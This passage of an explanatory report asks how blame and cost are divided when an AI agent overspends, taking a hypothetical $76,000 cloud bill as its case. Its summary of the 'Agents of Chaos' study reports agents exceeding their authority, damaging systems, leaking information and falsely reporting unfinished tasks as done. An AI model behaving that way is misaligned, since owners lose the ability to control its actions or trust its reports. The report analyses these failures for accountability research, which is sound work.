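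Xu also proposes smart contracts, programs that hold a payment until certain conditions are met. These could protect a buyer whose supplier never delivers. They would not have helped on the $76,000 night, because the cloud provider delivered every machine and would have met the conditions for payment 40 times.

A cash deposit is simpler. If a company had to set aside $50,000 before letting an agent deal with outsiders, a victim could be paid even if the company was insolvent or couldn't be found. Compulsory insurance would also protect victims, while tying up less money. If one agent in 1,000 caused a $76,000 loss each year, the average loss would be $76 per agent, and an insurer would charge that plus its costs and profit. The European Parliament suggested compulsory insurance for robots in the same 2017 resolution, and most drivers already have to buy insurance.

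The usual objection is that a person or company still pays the insurance premium or funds the deposit. Even if an agent earned its own fees, they would come from customers and would otherwise have gone to its owner. This is a correct objection to describing the agent as the one who pays, but it doesn't weaken the case for deposits and insurance. They make payment more reliable, which matters more to a victim than whose money it was, and they could do so without the agent having legal personality.

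Mukherjee and Chang reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. They think human and AI contributions can be so entangled that courts cannot tell who caused what. In those cases they would treat the two as equivalent when allocating responsibility, and they favour strict or no-fault liability for businesses in tort. The overnight job is a poor example of this problem, because the log and the instructions show fairly clearly that the engineer chose the limit per order and the agent chose the number of orders. Their argument is stronger for a long collaboration in which a person and an agent have repeatedly rewritten each other's plan.

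### What conduct can people demand of an agent?

An agent can be subject to a standard of conduct even if it cannot be liable for breaking it. Engineers also set standards for brakes, which cannot be liable either. When a brake fails, the standard helps to show whether the manufacturer, the mechanic or the driver was at fault.

OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI added the main rules for agents in September 2025. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) summarise later revisions in December 2025 and August 2026 without mentioning any change to these rules.

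Under the Model Spec, some of OpenAI's rules always come first, followed by instructions from the "developer" and then those from the user. A developer is a customer who builds a product with OpenAI's models. The nearest equivalent in this report is the operator, which is also Anthropic's term. Text that the agent finds on a web page has no authority by default, so the agent should not treat the words "order ten more machines" on a cloud provider's site as an instruction.

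This order of priority can reverse the one inside a company. Suppose the engineer has set a limit of $2,000 per order in a tool, and the finance director types "spend whatever it takes" into it. The model should follow the engineer's limit, even though the finance director is more senior. This is usually safer, but it means an authoriser who wants to change a limit has to ask the operator to do it.

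OpenAI also requires an agent and its user to agree on a "scope of autonomy" before the agent acts. The scope covers which parts of the task the agent may pursue, how much time and money it may spend, and when it must stop for approval. The agent must stay within the scope even when exceeding it seems to be in the user's interest. If it cannot finish the job within the scope, it should tell the user and ask for a wider scope. The same limits apply to any agents it delegates work to.

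OpenAI suggests recording the scope in a form that software can check, with fields for the permitted tools, the latest time and the maximum cost. Every scope must include a time after which the agent stops until someone confirms a new one. In OpenAI's example, a user tells the assistant to book everything for a four-day business trip to London. Before booking anything, the assistant proposes a total budget of $4,000 and a deadline of 24 hours, and asks whether that is right.

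If the agent in the $76,000 case had behaved as OpenAI describes, it would have proposed a spending limit before renting its first machine, and the engineer would have noticed that the instructions lacked one. The agent would then have had to stop and ask when it reached the agreed limit. This would have prevented most of the loss, despite the engineer's mistake.

Other rules concern side effects, which include buying things, deleting files and generating text that the user has to pay for. Codex's loop fits the last description well. Under these rules, the agent should prefer actions it can reverse and make a backup before those it cannot. If an instruction looks like a mistake, it should ask before doing anything costly. In one example, which is close to Summer Yue's experience with her inbox, a user asks the assistant to delete old promotional emails, and it offers to archive them instead.

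OpenAI does not want an agent to ask about everything, because users who must confirm trivial actions may start confirming every action out of habit. The agent must therefore judge which uncertainties matter. A fixed maximum cost requires much less judgement, so it is probably the most useful part of the scope.

The Model Spec is weak evidence of how agents behave, because OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow it. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how closely the models follow the Spec, which it describes as a "north star". A customer who lost money might cite the Spec to show what OpenAI considers careful conduct, but could not easily treat a stated aim as a promise.

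### Agency law as a specification

OpenAI compares its scope of autonomy to the scope of work that a consultant agrees with a client. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) takes the comparison with human agents much further. Deven Desai and Mark Riedl, a business law professor and a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, propose treating agency law as a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet, and then asking how engineers can satisfy it. They do not want courts to apply that law to software as if the software were a person.

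This avoids the question of whether an agent can owe a duty. A human agent must generally tell the principal, the person they act for, about facts the principal would want to know. An engineer can build software that does the same without believing that the software has any obligations. For the overnight job, such a specification might require the following.

| Duty of a human agent | Requirement for the software |
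|---|---|
| Stay within authority | Place no order that would take the night's total above the ceiling |
| Take reasonable care | Check whether existing machines can finish the job before renting another |
| Keep the principal informed | Report when spending passes the $3,000 estimate |
| Be loyal | Do not favour a cloud provider because it pays the agent's supplier a commission |

Desai and Riedl expect APIs, the interfaces through which one program requests services from another, to limit some of what agents can do. An agent can obtain only what the other company's interface offers, so a seller can refuse a request that a persuasive human buyer might have talked it into accepting. But this protects a company from overspending only if somebody has put a limit into the interface, because excessive orders can still be valid requests, as all 40 of the machine orders were.

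They also rely on alignment, the work of training models to behave as people intend, but find that computer science has largely left loyalty and conflicts of interest out of it. A leading textbook they quote defines a rational agent as one that selects actions expected to maximise its performance measure. Agency law starts with a principal, which this definition omits.

An agent's loyalty can be tested without a theory of what the agent wants. A tester could give the agent the same purchase 100 times when no seller pays a commission and 100 times when one seller does. If the agent chose that seller 50 times in the first set and 80 times in the second, at the same price and quality, the commission would very likely be influencing it.

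The claim that loyalty is missing may be slightly too strong. OpenAI's Model Spec forbids models from pursuing revenue for OpenAI as a goal. In one example, a user with little money asks about a paid plan, and the assistant replies that the free one may be enough. But a ranking of instructions does not determine whose interests an agent should serve. If Company Y tells Alice's assistant to prefer certain sellers, the Model Spec generally gives Y's instruction priority over Alice's. A human agent working for Alice would at least have to tell her about the arrangement.

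Desai and Riedl also want agents to explain themselves, both before they act and after a mistake, so that users can prevent or reverse what they do not want. An explanation beforehand seems more valuable. If an agent says, "I am about to place a third order, which will bring the total to $5,700," the user can check that statement against the order before the agent spends any money.

### How agents behaved towards their owners

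In *Agents of Chaos*, published in February 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues tested how agents treat the people they are supposed to work for. They set up agents with OpenClaw, the software that Summer Yue had used, and let 20 AI researchers interact with them for two weeks. Four of the named agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6.

Each agent had an owner, who set it up and could change or withdraw its permissions. In this report's terms, the owner was the operator and often the authoriser too. The agents ran around the clock on separate virtual machines, with email accounts, a chat service and lasting memory. They could run commands without restriction and edit their own operating instructions. The researchers included people who did not own the agents, and the organisers encouraged them to try to make the agents fail.

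Shapira and colleagues describe 11 cases. In some, agents obeyed people who had no authority over them or disclosed sensitive information. In others, they damaged systems or used computing resources without limit. Several agents reported finishing tasks they had not finished. One disabled its own email program to protect a secret, but did not reliably check that the secret was gone.

The false reports matter a great deal for accountability because an owner who has to explain what happened and fix it will often start with the agent's report. If the report is wrong, the owner may stop looking while the problem continues.

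Shapira and colleagues conclude that the agents could carry out tasks such as sending email but could not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them or when to defer to their owners. The agents often asked for detailed instructions, even when their owners had told them to work independently, but they could not be relied on to ask when it mattered.

The study shows that these failures can happen, but not how often. Participants were looking for failures, and the organisers had deliberately imposed no restrictions on the agents' tools. The software was also unreliable, and humans started most of the agents' actions. The agents resisted some attempts to misuse them, and newer models may do better. Still, a company that gives an agent broad access, assuming it will always ask its owner first, can no longer claim that nobody had reason to doubt that assumption.

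### When the agent fails to ask

A sensible human assistant would have phoned before placing the fortieth order, and many people will feel that the agent should bear part of the responsibility for not doing so. If it were assigned 30 per cent, its share of the $76,000 would be $22,800, which it cannot pay. The company, a supplier, an insurer or someone else would have to cover that amount, so assigning the agent a share would not reduce the total that others lose.

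The agent's failure still affects how much fault the humans bear, because that depends partly on what they could reasonably rely on the agent to do. If the engineer had told the agent to ask at $3,000, had tested that it did, and had no reason to expect it to stop asking, the engineer would have a fairly good defence. If the supplier had also advertised that feature, the company would have a better argument against the supplier, though the contract might make that argument worth little. An engineer who gave no such instruction and set no ceiling was relying only on the agent's judgement, which has become much harder to defend since the incidents and studies of 2026.

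If the agent reports that it has spent $3,800 and asks to continue, and the engineer clicks "approve", a human has made the decision. It may have been a bad decision, but the engineer can no longer say that the agent gave no warning.

The engineer does not have to take on the agent's part of the blame, though it may seem unfair that the agent cannot share the blame as a human assistant could. An engineer who was only slightly careless is only slightly to blame, however badly the agent performed. Nobody is to blame for the rest of the loss, and the company usually bears it, as it would bear the cost of an employee's honest mistake.

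## How is responsibility divided between the person who grants authority and the operator?

The agent cannot pay any of the $76,000 or usefully be blamed for it, so people and companies have to bear both the cost and the blame. The finance director (the authoriser) approved the job. The engineer (the operator) limited the price of each order but not the total. Lawyers, economists and computer scientists have defended several rules for dividing responsibility between two people in these roles, and the rules often make different people responsible.

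### Five rules

One common rule assigns responsibility according to control. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) explains that US courts look at the contract and the control a business exercised when deciding whether it is liable for a worker's actions. Employers are therefore usually liable for their employees' wrongs, while customers are usually not liable for an independent contractor's. In the $76,000 case, this rule suggests that the engineer was mainly responsible, because the engineer could change the agent's settings and switch it off. But the finance director also had some control, since the job needed the director's approval.

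Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, proposes an unusual version of this rule, the "Downstream Principle", under which whoever receives a request and could refuse it is responsible for accepting it. Taken literally, this would give some responsibility to the cloud provider, which could have refused the 40 orders but had no reason to. Burgess largely avoids this result by making the agent's owner ultimately responsible. Between the two employees, the principle points to the engineer, who could have refused to start the agent without a ceiling. But it assumes that people are free to refuse, and an employee who refuses a finance director may face retaliation.

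A second rule is that whoever benefits should bear the loss. German labour courts use this reasoning when they make employers share the cost of employees' mistakes, and UNCITRAL counts benefit among the factors that link an order to a person. Here that would be the company, which would have kept any profit from the job, but the rule is almost no help in dividing the blame between two people on salaries.

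Responsibility might instead depend on who knew about the risk. A 2026 opinion article in Observer, a US news site, describes a ruling by the federal judge Anne Conway in a case against Character Technologies and Google. A mother had sued the companies after her son died by suicide following months of conversation with a chatbot. Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed, reasoning that the companies had created the risk, could foresee the harm and had the power to do something about it. Her reasoning relied on control as well as knowledge. The case settled in January 2026, so it set no precedent.

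In the $76,000 case, the engineer was more likely to know that an agent can repeat an order, and the finance director was more likely to know how large a bill the company could afford. A rule that divides responsibility by what each person knew also has to cover what they should have known, or people could avoid responsibility by not asking.

Economists tend to prefer a fourth rule, under which liability falls on whoever could have prevented the accident most cheaply. Gabison and Xian trace it to a 1972 article by Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed. They note that this rule would often make AI providers liable, because users may be unable to recognise or correct a defect. Providers object that they cannot anticipate what customers will do with their products. Gabison and Xian think the two sides should settle liability by contract, but only after legislators and courts have made clear who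 bears the risk without such a contract.

The engineer could have cheaply prevented the overnight cost of $76,000, but a supplier might have done so for even less. If a supplier spent $50,000 to make a spending limit compulsory in a product with 10,000 customers, that would be $5 per customer.

Finally, some people hold that all the responsibility stays with whoever delegated the task. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) attributes this view to Chan and colleagues but questions it, arguing that pressing a start button is closer to activating a machine than to delegating a task. The distinction matters here because the finance director delegated the job and the engineer started the agent.

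In Roman law, a master's liability for a slave's dealings depended on what the master had authorised. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) explains that a slave was not a legal person but could do business with a fund that the master had set aside. If the slave acted on the master's direct orders, the master owed creditors the full amount. If the slave was managing the fund, the master owed no more than the fund was worth. Under the second rule, if the finance director's company had set aside $5,000, it would have owed only that amount, and the cloud provider would have lost $71,000. That would be hard on a provider that could not see how much the company had set aside.

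The five rules conflict less if they are applied to different questions. The company's benefit is a good reason to make it bear the cost. Control, knowledge and ease of prevention help to decide who was at fault. The delegation rule works best for accountability, because the person who handed over the job should have to explain that decision, even if somebody else made the mistake.

### The Hand test

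When US courts weigh the cost of a precaution against the harm it would probably have prevented, they are using the Hand test, named after Judge Learned Hand. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York harbour with nobody aboard and sank with its cargo of flour. Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner should have kept someone on it. Under his test, leaving out a precaution is careless if

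B < P × L

where B is the burden (the cost of the precaution), P is the probability of the accident without it, and L is the size of the loss. He concluded that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours.

If the engineer had set a cumulative limit of $5,000, it would have saved at least $71,000. If a run like this happens on 1 night in 100, the expected saving is $710 a night. Setting the limit might take an hour of the engineer's time, worth perhaps $100. Leaving it out was careless, because that is much less than the expected saving from a single night.

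Nobody knows whether the chance is 1 in 100, but the omission was careless if such runs happen more often than about once in 710 nights ($100 ÷ $71,000, or about 0.14 per cent). The case is stronger for an agent that works every night, because the engineer has to set the limit only once. At 1 in 100, the expected saving over 20 nights is $14,200 (20 × $710).

The $100 leaves out the cost of stopping a job that the company wanted to finish. Suppose 1 job in 10 needs more than $5,000, and each interruption costs the company $1,000. This adds an average of $100 a night, so the burden rises to $200, still well below $710. If each interruption cost $10,000, the burden would be $1,100, and a $5,000 limit would fail the test. That would justify a higher limit rather than no limit, since a limit of $15,000 would still have saved at least $61,000.

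The test also treats a 1 per cent chance of losing $71,000 the same as a certain loss of $710. This is reasonable for a large company, but a small one that could not survive the bill should be more careful than the formula requires.

### Dividing the $76,000

The company owes the cloud provider $76,000. The first two orders, which cost $3,800, were for computing time that the company probably wanted anyway, so the avoidable loss is about $72,200. The company will normally bear that loss too, because employers seldom recover the cost of an ordinary mistake from their staff.

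The Hand test shows that somebody should have set a limit, but it doesn't show who. Asking "What is the most this could cost?" would have taken the finance director less than a minute, compared with an hour for the engineer's work. But the question would have achieved nothing unless the engineer had then done that work.

The engineer still seems more at fault. Setting limits was the operator's job, and an engineer who gives an agent a purchasing limit should realise that several small orders can add up to a large one. Employers have rules against splitting purchases for this reason. The finance director's mistake was to approve an estimate without asking what would happen if it was wrong. No formula gives the exact shares, so if a court had to express them as percentages, it could defensibly assign 70 to the engineer and 30 to the finance director, or 60 and 40.

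These percentages describe blame. A 70 per cent share would cost the engineer $50,540 only if the company tried to recover the entire avoidable loss from the two employees and the law allowed it. The company may also deserve some of the blame if it let staff run purchasing agents without requiring a total for each job, because other employees could easily make the same mistake.

The design of the agent product also affects the division. Mukherjee and Chang would have courts examine a system's goals, its ability to predict consequences and its safeguards for evidence of the choices made by the people behind it. If the settings page had a box for a limit on the nightly total, leaving it blank would count against the engineer. If there was no such box, the supplier would deserve more of the blame. The engineer might have had to spend $2,000 building a limit, which would not have been justified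 under the Hand test for a single night, though it would have been for 20.

If the agent had harmed an outsider, the authoriser and the operator might have been careless in different ways. Gabison and Xian distinguish negligent selection, which means choosing an agent without reasonable checks, from negligent supervision, which means failing to monitor or control it. The authoriser who chooses the agent is more exposed to a claim of negligent selection, and the operator to a claim of negligent supervision. When an agent gives part of its work to other agents, Gabison and Xian think a bad choice of those agents is more likely to count as negligent supervision.

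### If the facts were different

Small changes to the story can move most of the blame without moving the cost.

| Change to the $76,000 case | Who bears the cost | Who is at fault |
|---|---|---|
| The finance director refused a limit to save time | The company | Mainly the finance director |
| The engineer knew about the risk and never mentioned it | The company, unless it can recover some from the engineer | Mainly the engineer |
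| Both took care and the agent still overspent | The company, less anything a supplier owes it | Neither of them |
| The authoriser is a customer and the operator is another business | Whoever holds the cloud account, unless the contract moves the cost | Mainly the operator |

Suppose the engineer proposed a $5,000 limit and the finance director said there was no time. Under a strict control rule, the engineer would still be to blame, because they could have refused to start the agent. This seems too harsh when a superior has heard about the risk and decided to accept it. Whether the finance director was careless depends on what the delay would have cost. If the company would have lost nothing by waiting an hour, refusing the limit was careless. If it would have missed a deadline worth $2,000, the limit would have cost $2,100 in total, well above the expected saving of $710, and refusing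 it was reasonable even though it turned out badly.

The finance director is less responsible when the engineer knows about the risk and says nothing. Someone who approves a routine $3,000 job can expect a competent engineer to mention that the bill might be 25 times as large. If the engineer had seen the same agent repeat orders a month earlier, staying silent would be much worse than an oversight, and under a scale like Germany's the engineer might have to pay part of the loss. The finance director would still bear some responsibility, because anyone who approves unattended spending by an agent has had good reason to ask about a spending limit since the DN42 bill became public in May 2026.

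A large loss can also occur when both employees took care. Suppose the engineer set and tested the $5,000 limit and the finance director checked the results, but a fault in the supplier's software stopped the limit from counting orders. The two employees could have paid someone $300 to watch the agent all night. But if a tested limit fails only once in 10,000 nights, the expected loss is less than $8 a night, so the Hand test would not require this. The company still has to pay the cloud provider. It may have a claim against the supplier, but a cap on the supplier's liability would probably leave the company with most of the loss.

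The division of cost can differ most from the division of fault when the operator is another business. Suppose a small firm pays an operator $500 a month to run the agent, and the operator chose the $2,000 limit but set no limit on total spending. The operator is mainly at fault, because it knows its agent better than the customer does and could set sensible limits for all its customers at once. The customer would share the fault if, for example, it had asked the operator to remove a limit.

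The customer's loss may depend more on whose cloud account the orders went through than on who was careless. If they went through the customer's account, the provider bills the customer. Where the operator's contract caps its liability at a year's fees, the customer can recover at most $6,000 of the $72,200. If the orders went through the operator's account, the provider bills the operator, which then has to persuade the customer to pay the amount above the $3,000 it approved. The customer would have good grounds to refuse.

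### Does delegating a decision shift the blame?

A fair division depends on what each person could have done. Experiments suggest that who made the final decision also strongly influences how people assign responsibility.

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, put students in Zurich into groups of four to divide 20 points, each worth three Swiss francs. Player A could choose a fair division of five points each, or an unfair one that gave A and B nine each and the other two players one each. A could instead delegate the choice to B. One of the other two players could then give up a point to take away up to seven points from the rest of the group.

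A lost an average of 4.27 points as punishment for choosing the unfair division directly, but only 1.31 points when A delegated and B chose it. In that case, B lost 3.96 points. Delegating reduced A's punishment by about 69 per cent, even though A gained just as much from the unfair division. Players seem to have understood this, since only 17 per cent delegated when nobody could punish them, compared with 56 per cent when somebody could.

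In another version, A could delegate to a computerised die with a 40 per cent chance of choosing the unfair division. A lost 2.98 points when the die chose the unfair division, compared with 4.64 when A chose it directly. Delegating to the die reduced A's loss, but by much less than delegating to a person did.

Bartling and Fischbacher explain the punishments with a measure of responsibility. Each player's share depends on how much their action raised the probability of the unfair result, and none is assigned to chance. Suppose leaving out the limit raised the probability of a night costing $76,000 from zero to 1 per cent, and the agent's choices then raised it to 100 per cent. The agent carries 99 per cent of the responsibility and the humans 1 per cent if we count it as a player, but the humans carry all of it if we treat the agent's choices as chance. The second approach is better for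 deciding who must answer for the loss, since the agent cannot pay for it.

People do not always treat machines that way. In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) gave participants five minutes to solve ten logic puzzles. Each participant then chose whether their own score or an agent's would affect another person's pay. The agent was either another participant or an algorithm that performed as well as the participants. The other person could then reward or punish the decision. Delegators fared significantly better when the agent that did badly was a machine, but when the agent did well, it made no difference whether it was a machine. This experiment is closer to the overnight job than the Zurich game is, because the harm came from a mistake and not from selfishness.

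Feier and colleagues found no significant difference in how often people delegated to machines and to humans, so their participants do not seem to have expected this leniency. But Hüholt and Szech (2026) found that people delegated more often to AI in an experiment with a real donation at stake. *Whistleblowers can contain the unethical externalities of human-AI delegation* (Purcell, Köbis and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which people were more likely to request profitable misconduct from AI agents than from human ones. In the paper's own study, 300 observers could pay to report an unethical instruction, and they were no more lenient when it was addressed to an AI agent than when it was addressed to a human.

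Other studies give reason to doubt that a machine always protects the person who uses it. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, which surveyed people in the US, Japan and Germany about military cases, found no significant difference in how much they blamed a human–robot team and an all-human one. In a lending game described in *Delegation to Humans and Algorithms in Financial Decision Making* (2026), borrowers were less likely to repay a lender who had delegated the decision, and less likely still if the lender had used an algorithm. They said such lenders seemed to have made little effort. A finance director who leaves everything to an agent might meet the same reaction.

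The results may differ partly because the experiments measure different things. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants' punishment of decision-makers did not match how responsible they said those people were. The results may also depend on how people see the machine. Joo (2024), in *It’s the AI’s fault, not mine*, found that people who attribute a human-like mind to an AI system are more likely to blame it. A company that gives its agent a name and calls it a colleague may therefore make it easier for staff to shift blame onto it.

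Managers also tend to judge decisions by their results. *Ain't blaming you* (Ismagilova and Ploner, 2025) found in an investment experiment that the outcome heavily influenced how people judged a decision, whether the person being judged had made it or left it to an algorithm. A company will probably hold an inquiry into an engineer's failure to set a ceiling only after a large loss, even though the failure was just as careless on the nights when nothing happened.

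### The nearest human

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has warned about a different injustice, in which the blame falls on a person who had little real control. She coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this because the person protects the automated system and the company behind it from blame, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver in a crash.

A well-known but imperfect example is the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car hit in Arizona in 2018 while driving itself. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had some control, since she could have braked. But US accident investigators criticised Uber for poor oversight of its drivers, and people are bad at monitoring a car that nearly always drives itself.

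Experiments support part of Elish's warning. *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* (Oexl, 2013) reports a variation on the Zurich game in which the intermediary could choose only between two unfair divisions. Players still punished the intermediary more than when the first player chose one of those divisions directly.

The engineer in the original $76,000 case could have prevented most of the loss with one hour's work, and so was not a moral crumple zone. The engineer whose limit the finance director refused would become one if the company blamed whoever had last changed the settings. So would a junior technician who was told to approve orders overnight but not given the estimate or the authority to stop the job. Before blaming the nearest person, a company should ask what that person knew, what they could have changed and whether they could realistically have refused.

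### Named people and useful records

When UK auditors use AI tools, accountability remains with audit firms and "Responsible Individuals", the people authorised to sign audit reports for a firm, according to the Financial Reporting Council's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026). The Council (FRC), which regulates auditors, published guidance in March 2026 on using AI agents and similar tools in audits. "You can't blame it on the box," said Mark Babington, the FRC official in charge of standards, in Scottish Financial News' *Auditors told they cannot blame AI for failures*.

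This is close to the rule that responsibility stays with whoever delegated the work, but it avoids a weakness of that rule by holding the firm accountable as well as the individual. The person who signs an audit may have had no part in building the tool, but the firm chose it and decided how staff should use it.

The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) leaves much to professional judgement and does not require firms to name an owner for each tool. It suggests rules for what an agent may do, when it may repeat a step and when it needs a person's authorisation. It also suggests that people review the agent's work at set points, such as before it takes certain actions or after it has run for a certain time. The FRC wants reviewers who can spot mistakes and who know that people tend to trust automated systems too readily. A technician who clicks "approve" without knowing the estimated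 cost would not meet that standard.

The guidance applies only to audit firms and covers the quality of audits, not who pays for a loss. Other companies could still divide responsibility the same way. In the $76,000 case, the finance director would answer for the decision to run the job, and the engineer for the agent's limits. Observer's article recommends naming a person for each system who has the authority to change it or shut it down. That authority is essential because without it the named person would be a moral crumple zone, chosen in advance to take the blame for a system they can't control.

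Naming a responsible person is of limited use if nobody can find out what happened. In one of the FRC's examples, an AI tool selects contracts for auditors to test. The audit file records why the tool suited the job, which contracts it selected, what signs of risk it found in them and what tests the auditors carried out. The firm keeps the technical documents centrally. Observer's article recommends recording what a customer asked, what data the system retrieved, what it sent and what it did. Where several companies' systems work together, the records should also show what each system passed to the next. The article acknowledges that companies may resist this because the records would also show who made a mistake.

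For the overnight job, an investigator would need:

- the finance director's approval, including the estimate and any ceiling;
- every version of the agent's instructions and limits, with the name of whoever changed them and the time;
- any limit that somebody proposed and somebody else refused, with the reason;
- the results of tests on the limits, and the versions of the model and software in use;
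- each order, with the running total at that moment;
- each alert or request for approval, who received it and what they did.

The cloud provider's bill would show most of the information about the orders, but not whether the finance director had refused a limit or the engineer had never suggested one. A line in the approval record could settle that, such as "Engineer proposed $5,000 total. Director refused, no time." Without it, the company would have to rely on the memories of the director and the engineer, who each have a good reason to blame the other.
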